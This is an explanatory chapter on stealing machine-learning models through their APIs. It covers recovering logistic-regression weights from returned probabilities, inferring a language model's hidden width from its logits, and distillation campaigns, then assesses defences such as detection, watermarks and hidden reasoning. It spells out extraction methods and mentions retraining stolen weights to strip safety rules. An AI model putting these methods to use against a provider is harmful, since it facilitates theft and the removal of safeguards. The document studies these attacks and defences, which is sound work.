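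Researchers usually measure a copy's fidelity on realistic inputs, so a copy with high fidelity may still disagree with the original on other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks output zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker has to find that fraction to copy them completely. For a network with 30 units that takes ten numbers, each with 256 possible values, this could take about 10²⁴ queries. Similarly, a copy of a backdoored classifier made from ordinary queries would probably lack the backdoor, because none of the queries would contain the trigger.

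### Three queries for three parameters

The loan model has no hidden units, so an attacker can recover its exact parameters. Statisticians call this kind of model a *logistic regression*. Suppose that after training the loan model's formula is

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt + 0.5

The attacker knows what type of model it is but not the three numbers. The formula that converts this score into a probability p works in reverse too:

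score = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

Each probability that the API returns therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. Three well-chosen queries are enough:

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | The offset is 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 | The weight for income is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | The weight for debt is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

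A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to copy it if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. Random inputs nearly always meet this condition. The number of training records doesn't matter, so the same three queries would copy this model even if a bank had trained it on 100 million loans.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that this simple method worked on real services. In tests on their own computers, they recovered two-class logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

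They also attacked models running on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. The BigML models were *decision trees*, which apply a series of tests to the input, such as whether the debt is above $5,000, and give a label and a confidence value at the end of each path. A tree gives no equations to solve, but the confidence value often differs from path to path, so it shows which path an input took. The attacker changes one entry at a time and notes when the value changes, which reveals the tests. BigML also accepted inputs with blank entries. Copying the credit-risk model that Kumar and colleagues cite took 1,150 queries with blank entries and would have taken 1,722 without them.

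| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested. The digits model has 64 inputs and ten classes, so it has 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 parameters, and the attack used 650 queries, one per parameter. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so this copy cost about seven cents. The income model took more queries because Amazon transformed the inputs before passing them to the model, and the researchers had to work out the transformation.

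Tramèr and colleagues copied only models they had trained in their own accounts, on public data, and they reported the problem to the companies in February 2016. The models were small, and the researchers knew or could guess their type.

### What hiding the probabilities changed

The API can make this harder by returning only "approve" or "refuse", without a probability. The attacker then has no equations to solve, but can still search for the boundary between the two answers. In the toy model, with debt set to 1, the answer changes when income passes 0.25. Finding that point takes several queries because the attacker has to keep halving the interval that contains it.

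An attacker can use points on the boundary to work out the ratios between the parameters, but not their size. A model with weights 4 and −2 and an offset of 1 would give different probabilities from the original but approve and refuse exactly the same people, which is enough for a fraudster who only needs to know what gets approved.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries copying then requires. The table gives the average number of queries, with the copy's agreement with the original in brackets.

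| Target | API returns probabilities | API returns only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic regression with more classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

Hiding the probabilities made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive but did not prevent it. At Amazon's price, 26,000 queries would still cost only $2.60. The researchers doubted that copying the neural networks would save an attacker any money over paying for predictions.

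Rounding the probabilities helped less than returning only labels. Probabilities with four or five decimal places were as useful to the attacker as unrounded ones. With two or three places, the attack on logistic regressions was weaker, but still far better than with labels alone. In the toy model, for example, if the API returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and an offset of 0.49, which are close enough to the true values for most purposes. Some decision trees were better protected, because rounding gave different paths the same confidence value. An API that explains its decisions may reveal more about the model than the probabilities do.

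### How a language model's scores reveal its width

Recovering every parameter gets much harder as networks grow deeper. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) tested extraction on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 units each, about 14,500 parameters in total. The best earlier method could not get past the third hidden layer, even when the researchers assumed it had recovered the preceding layers perfectly.

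A language model is far larger, and many of these methods need tiny changes to the input, which text does not allow. But its last step is simple. The network condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, its final *hidden layer*, and multiplies that list by a fixed table of weights to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The length of the hidden layer is the model's *width*, which developers often keep secret because it roughly indicates the model's total size.

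Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a width of 2. Call the two hidden numbers u and v, and suppose the weights give these scores:

A = u, B = v, C = u + v, D = u − v

Three prompts might produce the following results. The attacker sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers (u, v) | Scores for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
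| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

Each row has four scores, but the last row adds no information because it equals twice the row for prompt 1 plus the row for prompt 2. The scores for any later prompt will also be a mixture of those two rows, because only two numbers determine them. The smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built is called the *rank*. Here it is 2, the same as the width.

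In general, if W is the table of weights and H holds the hidden numbers for many prompts, the table of scores is

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ width

An attacker can find the width of a language model's hidden layer by collecting the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary on enough varied prompts. The number of linearly independent score vectors equals the width, unless the model leaves part of the layer unused. The method works because vocabularies are much larger than hidden layers. The Llama models that Meta released in 2023, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden layers between 4,096 and 8,192 wide.

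*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this argument into an attack. Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of others. To get around this, the researchers measured how much each additional direction contributed to the scores and looked for a sudden drop. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Their estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 directions at normal precision.

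The researchers then tested five commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. The APIs did not return complete lists of scores but returned enough information to reconstruct them. The researchers found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which nobody had confirmed before. They also recovered both models' entire final table of weights for under $20. OpenAI confirmed the widths, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

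Even this attack recovered only an equivalent of the model's final table of weights, not an exact copy. Many different tables can produce the same scores if the hidden numbers change to match. For example, doubling every hidden number and halving every weight in the table leaves the scores unchanged.

OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had recovered the correct width of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, but asked them not to publish it. The researchers estimated that recovering the model's final table would cost up to $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version, and did not try. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of the model's width, about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

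The set of score lists that a model can produce works like a signature, so Finlayson and colleagues noted that customers can also use it to check whether a provider has changed the model without notice. They suggested that companies might leave the weakness in place because of this benefit to customers.

The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) relied on two features of OpenAI's and Google's APIs, one that showed probabilities and one that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. According to the attackers' blog post of the same name, they warned the affected companies in December 2023. By early March 2024, Google and then OpenAI had limited the use of the two features together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never let users adjust scores.

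### What is left of this attack

Providers have tightened their APIs further since then. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries used in 2024. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most commercial providers now show a probability only for the token the model produced.

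Ellis and colleagues could still estimate a model's width from this, with an average error of 23% across 32 open models. They were within 10% for 12 models and exactly right for four. For models with at least three billion parameters, they could also estimate the total number of parameters with an average error of about 53%, provided they had the width right. With an error of that size, they might estimate a model with 10 billion parameters at 5 billion or 15 billion.

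For models with billions of parameters, the new method needs more than 200 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate would cost over $200,000, whereas finding the exact width of ada cost about $1 in 2024. Smaller details are still cheap to find. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified a commercial model's number format from 20 probabilities returned by a single query.

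None of this brings an attacker close to having a full copy of the model. The rank argument works for the final table because that step only multiplies and adds. The earlier layers do more complicated calculations, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to those layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, also consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. An attacker who wants a useful product would do better to copy what the model can do.

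### Distillation copies skill without parameters

In *distillation*, a *student* model learns from the outputs of a *teacher* model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes model extraction when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect prompts that cover the skill in question.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers.
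3. Train the student to give a high probability to each token of those answers.

The student usually starts as an open model that already writes fluently. It can differ from the teacher in design and size, and its parameters will not resemble the teacher's.

The method also works on classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues considered a thief who uses part of a public collection of 1.3 million photographs to copy a classifier trained on one billion private ones. The thief doesn't need the private photographs or their labels, because the classifier labels the public ones.

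Text is enough to train the student, though scores would help. Suppose a prompt ends with "The application was", and the teacher gives "approved" a probability of 0.7, "refused" 0.2 and "delayed" 0.1. An attacker who can see these probabilities needs only one query. An attacker who sees only text gets one word per query, but over 1,000 queries about 700 of the answers will be "approved", 200 "refused" and 100 "delayed". Training on those answers uses the same loss as for the loan model, and the average loss depends on the student's probabilities as follows.

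| "Approved" | "Refused" | "Delayed" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's, so training on the teacher's text pushes the student towards those hidden probabilities, though more slowly than training on the probabilities themselves. In practice, the attacker sends many different prompts rather than asking the same question 1,000 times, and the student learns patterns that the answers have in common.

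Long answers also contain the steps that lead to a result. A student that sees only "17 × 24 = 408" learns one fact. If the teacher writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student sees a method it can apply to other numbers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) calls such written-out steps *reasoning traces*. Developers train some models to produce them, and others do so when a user asks.

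*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to a company's AI legal adviser and trains a cheaper model on the adviser's reasoning and citations. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and cost $10 per million tokens, the attacker would pay $500 for 50 million tokens of training text.

An attacker who wants a capable model has no reason to copy the original's mistakes. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an earlier attack on code-writing models in which the attackers checked the answers and discarded poor ones before training. This lowers fidelity but can raise accuracy, so the copy could outperform the original at a particular task.

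Researchers disagree about how much ability a model gains through distillation. Gudibande and colleagues, cited by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *From Models to Services*, found that imitation mostly copies a model's style and seldom its factual knowledge or abilities. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which copies matched or beat the original on relevant benchmarks. These findings can both be true, because a few thousand answers may be enough to teach a narrow task to a student model that already has most of the necessary ability, but they can't supply all the facts a much larger model has learned. A student may also sound like its teacher long before it is as reliable, so a quick look at its answers is a poor test of how well the copying worked.

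### Memorised data and stolen files

Some attackers use queries to extract a model's training data rather than copy the model. Language models memorise part of their training text, and certain inputs make them repeat it word for word. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that made ChatGPT output training data at about 150 times the normal rate. Such attacks may harm people whose addresses or phone numbers were in the data, and they don't give the attacker the model's general abilities. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate problem, although Zhao and colleagues include it under model extraction.

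Copying a model can expose its training data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted an uncommon type of classifier that stores some of its training examples in its parameters. From one trained on handwritten digits, they recovered recognisable versions of individual training images. They also copied a face-recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of the 40 people it had learned to recognise. This took about 41,000 queries, compared with an estimated 800,000 for reconstructing the faces directly from the original model's outputs.

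A thief who steals the weights file gets an exact copy of the model, because the file contains every parameter. No set of queries to a large language model can provide such a copy. The thief can run the stolen model without limits, retrain it to remove its safety rules, and use its gradients to design attacks on the original. Stealing the file requires an insider or a break-in, and companies can protect it with standard access controls and encryption.

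## How much copying happens, and what stops it?

A company can keep its model's parameters secret, but selling access to the model means answering queries. In February 2026, three American developers reported that competitors were using this access for distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and collected its models' answers. Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

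The most detailed report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter reported in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure for May to July at over 151 million. It accused seven Chinese companies in all and gave counts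 for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together. Even if all of the first 28.8 million exchanges are included in the 151 million, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is roughly 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the copying sped up after Anthropic's complaint, or Anthropic had since linked more accounts to Alibaba.

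These are not counts of training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but the report doesn't give the share.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies estimated that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

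### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, so its totals for suspicious traffic deserve some trust. But it has to infer who sent the requests, and it did so from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the records behind them. Outsiders would find it even harder to establish what the answers contributed to the finished models.

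Anthropic also has an interest, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China. Good Chinese models might suggest that those limits are failing if copying did not help explain them, and Anthropic argued in its February post that the attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls". Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that the companies may have gone public to build a case against Chinese competitors, TechInformed reports. The US government has an interest too. The White House made its own accusation of "industrial-scale" copying in April, a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

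The agencies' advisory gives inconsistent dates. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give and too late to have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, since DeepSeek kept updating it, but then their end date is wrong. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough, so the mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it suggests that nobody checked the list carefully.

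The list for Moonshot is odd for a different reason. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to collect that model's answers.

Anthropic and the agencies both name the same five companies. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies also allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. These differences suggest that the agencies didn't simply repeat Anthropic's findings, but they also mean that some accusations come from only one source.

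Chinese researchers' own publications provide better independent evidence. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These documents show that distillation of American models is common in China and that some researchers see no need to hide it, but they don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or the enormous totals.

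### The replies

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November or to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later, so his opinion isn't neutral either.

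Distillation is an ordinary technique, and American and Chinese companies borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American companies whose products run on Chinese open models. But a company that publishes an open model has invited others to build on it, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its complaint is also about false identities and stolen payment details, not only distillation.

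### How much do the copies gain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

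The agencies went further than the US official and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of answers a company collects doesn't show how much its model improved. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do with their own models. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

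A rough calculation shows why both views are possible. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of answer, they would total 151 billion tokens. That would be a small part of a leading model's training data, since initial training uses trillions of tokens. But it would be a huge amount for post-training, when the model learns to reason and to act as an agent, and Anthropic says the campaigns targeted those skills.

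Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Reuters agreed and added that distillation does not remove the need for advanced chips. The claim that distillation explains most of China's progress is therefore unproven, though it probably explains some.

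### What the law covers

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission to do this. A company that ignores these terms breaks a contract, which gives the developer grounds to close its account or sue. However, a judgment from an American court is hard to enforce against a company in China.

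Copyright offers less protection. US law requires a human author, so a developer probably has no copyright in text that its model wrote. Even if it did, copyright protects wording, not the skills that a student model is meant to acquire. TechInformed likewise describes the restrictions in Anthropic's case as contractual. Fortune (2026) pointed out that copyright is also an awkward subject for Anthropic, which had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case against it.

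Trade-secret law might cover some of this copying. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but not reverse engineering. A model's answers are hard to call secret when any customer can buy them. Reasoning traces that the developer hides are more likely to qualify, and opening an account under a false name may count as misrepresentation. How a court would apply these rules to a language model is uncertain.

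Using stolen credit cards or login credentials is a crime whatever the user does with the answers. But US export controls don't currently cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Anthropic has asked the government for help.

### Four kinds of defence

The most obvious defence is to spot suspicious queries and block the accounts behind them. Developers have to compare accounts with each other to do this, because a single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The 16 million exchanges in the February report average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. Blocking accounts doesn't end a campaign. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it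 linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to others.

Developers can also alter the answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. One way is to hide the reasoning trace and show customers only a short summary, so that the student trains on the result but not the method. Claude now summarises its reasoning for this purpose.

A third defence marks the model's answers so that copies can be detected. In a common design, a secret key selects a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favours those tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. A model that wasn't trained on it should choose about 250 favoured tokens in every 1,000. If a suspected copy chooses 300, the probability of this happening by chance is well below 1 in 1,000. The mark doesn't prevent copying, but it could support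 a complaint afterwards.

The fourth defence needs no preparation. The developer puts the same questions to its own model and the suspected copy and checks how often their answers match. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence of copying, because two accurate models will give the same correct answers even if neither was copied from the other.

### Ten defences against six methods of copying

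Inventors of defences usually test them with their own choice of models, data and copying method, which makes the results hard to compare. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a common test. It compared six copying methods under similar conditions, then tried ten defences, mostly against three of those methods. The copier could see only text. In the main comparison, the teacher was an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the student was a Llama model with 8 billion, and each method could send 1,000 queries.

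After copying, the student models averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The simplest method, SeqKD, which just trains the student on the teacher's answers, was within 0.02 points of the best. Two more elaborate methods, LoRD and GAD, scored lowest, at 57.4% and 55.8%.

These scores don't show how much the students gained, because Liu and colleagues do not report the students' scores before copying. The nearest substitute for those scores is their test with only 100 queries, which they ran for four of the methods.

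| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: train on the teacher's answers | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA: also learn to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's own | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| Model Leeching: keep only the final answer from each reply | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| QEDKS: generate new questions from a few starting ones | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |

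Using a hundred times as many queries raised the average score by half a point at best and lowered it by more than five points at worst. The student model was already a capable assistant, so it could probably have achieved most of its score before it was trained on any answers. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a few thousand general questions can transfer a large model's abilities. It also can't settle the argument about China, where the campaigns were thousands of times larger and focused on particular skills.

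To test the defences, Liu and colleagues used a different pair of models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, and again allowed 1,000 queries. Two of the three detectors of suspicious queries, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch from QEDKS, which expands three starting questions into nearly 1,000 related ones, so its queries look alike. SeqKD drew its questions from a varied pool, most of them written by real users. MMD flagged none of its batches and SEAT flagged 5%. The third detector, PRADA, flagged innocent queries more often than either kind of attack. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the researchers checked only four innocent batches. A detector that flagged none of the four could still wrongly flag nearly half of innocent batches in the long run.

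Three other defences alter the teacher's answers. ADS picks words that should be bad for training a student, DOGe adjusts the teacher's last layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer. The table gives the students' average accuracy.

| Copying method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
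| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

ADS lowered the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points. No other combination lowered a student's score by much more than one point, and two raised it slightly.

The three kinds of mark did no better. One, called Radioactivity, uses the secret-key design described above. Its detector found no convincing trace in the SeqKD student but an apparently overwhelming one in the QEDKS student, with a calculated probability of about 1 in 39 million of occurring by chance. But a QEDKS student trained on unmarked answers produced almost the same figure. A developer who relied on the calculation would have accused a model that had never been trained on marked answers. Liu and colleagues discovered this only because they had trained a matching clean model, which a developer investigating a competitor would not have.

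Rewriting the marked answers before training weakened the Radioactivity signal, which was already faint. It also lowered the student model's accuracy, by 2 points with one form of rewriting and by more than 9 with another.

The last defence, DuFFin, compared suspects with the teacher on 508 multiple-choice questions. The SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with the teacher about 25% of the time, less than the same student did before any copying (28%). The QEDKS copy reached 47%, but an ordinary Qwen assistant that had copied nothing in the experiment reached 71%, so the test would have identified the wrong model as the copy. That comparison may be unfair to DuFFin, because the assistant came from the same developer as the teacher and probably had similar training. But even without the two Qwen assistants used as controls, the copies outscored the remaining models in only two of six comparisons,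 where guessing would give three.

These failures may be partly due to how little copying took place. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, SeqKD adjusted the student only about 31 times, in small steps. A student that has barely changed can hardly pick up a mark or the teacher's habits, and bad answers can't do it much harm. QEDKS took more steps and larger ones, and several defences affected or detected it more than any other method. Marks and comparison tests might therefore work better against a company that trains on millions of answers. The benchmark does show that a defence's success against one method of copying is little evidence that it will work against another.

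### What honest customers and researchers pay

Few customers are copiers, so even a good detector can flag far more honest customers than copiers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would flag 90 copiers and 9,999 honest customers. If the company banned every flagged account, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

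Anthropic asks some suspected accounts to verify their identity and bans those that don't. This is milder than an immediate ban, but it ends anonymous use for people who may have good reasons for it. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers often used those routes. Detection can also require someone to look at what customers send. Anthropic's September report describes the contents of requests from people who thought they were using a Chinese model, including an engineer whose messages contained live passwords.

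Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts customers whom nobody suspects of copying. When an AI agent makes a mistake, a programmer can learn more from the original steps than from a summary. Safety researchers also lose evidence about whether a model planned something it didn't mention in its answer.

The agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer may never find out that their answers are slightly worse, whereas an error message would let them complain. Independent evaluators are especially likely to be mistaken for copiers because they also send many similar questions. MMLU, one of the six tests in the benchmark, has 14,042 questions in the same format. If a developer degraded the answers to an evaluator, the evaluator would publish a wrong score for the model that other customers use.

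## Can anyone tell why a model reached its decision?

An evaluator can score a model's answers without knowing how the model produced them. An applicant who is refused a loan because of a model's decision wants to know the reason, but often even the model's developers can't explain it.

The three-parameter loan model's decisions are easy to explain. An applicant with an income of $10,000 and a debt of $40,000 scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the model rejects anyone who scores below zero. But the applicant can't do this calculation if the bank keeps the formula secret to protect its investment or to stop people gaming it. A court can order the bank to disclose the formula.

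Disclosing a model's parameters helps much less when the model is large. Reading a billion parameters at one per second, day and night, would take about 32 years. The reader would probably learn little about any one decision, because a single parameter in a neural network usually has no meaning of its own. In the loan model, w₁ is the weight of income, but in a network, income affects the result through thousands of parameters that also carry the effects of everything else on the form.

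Researchers have therefore developed methods that examine a trained model and produce a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of how it reached one decision. A convincing explanation can still have low *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches what actually determined the output.

### Four kinds of explanation

*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), builds a simple stand-in for the model that has to be accurate only near one case. For a refused applicant, the procedure is:

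1. Create thousands of artificial applicants by varying the entries on the real form.
2. Get the model's score for each.
3. Give more weight to the artificial applicants who are most like the real one.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to these scores and report its weights as the explanation.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing its explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

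The result depends on what counts as "near". Suppose a model gives a score of 0.2 to every income below $40,000 and 0.8 to every income above it, and the applicant earns $38,000. Income appears to have no effect if the artificial applicants earn between $37,000 and $39,000, but a large effect if they earn between $28,000 and $48,000.

*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who win a prize together could divide it fairly. In SHAP, the players are the entries on the form, and the prize is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the model gives these approval scores:

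| What the model knows | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this applicant | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.7 |
| Credit history only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If income comes first, it raises the score by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. If it comes after credit history, it raises the score by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so income gets 0.25. History adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so it gets 0.15. The two values add up to 0.4, which is exactly the gap between 0.5 and 0.9. In general, if v(S) is the score when the model knows the set of entries S, the value of entry i is

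φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where S contains the entries that come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the shares add up to the total, and another is that a player who never contributes anything gets nothing. The exact calculation soon becomes expensive, since a form with 20 entries has over a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

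Most models need a complete form, so the method has to fill in any missing entries, and the conditions don't specify how. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income and a high rent, the other half have a low income and a low rent, and the model looks only at income. It gives a score of 0.9 for a high income and 0.1 for a low one. For an applicant with a high income, one version of the method fills in the missing entries from randomly chosen applicants and assigns 0.4 to income and 0 to rent. Another fills them in from applicants who share the known entries and assigns 0.2 to each, although the model ignores rent. The first result describes the model better, but computing it requires scoring people with high rents and low incomes, who don't exist in this data.

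For pictures, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the decision. In the simplest version, software calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score for a class, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Attackers use much the same calculation to make adversarial examples.

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant with a score of −1.5 would have got the loan with $7,500 more income or $15,000 less debt. Finding the smallest such change is similar to finding an adversarial example, except that the applicant must be able to make the change honestly. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with a single query, which isn't possible with LIME or SHAP explanations. But there are usually many counterfactuals for one refusal, and the company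 chooses which to give. The bank may also retrain the model before the applicant has paid off the $15,000, so the change may no longer be enough to get the loan.

### Maps that look the same for a broken model

A saliency map that highlights a bird's beak may not be good evidence that the classifier recognised the beak. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all.

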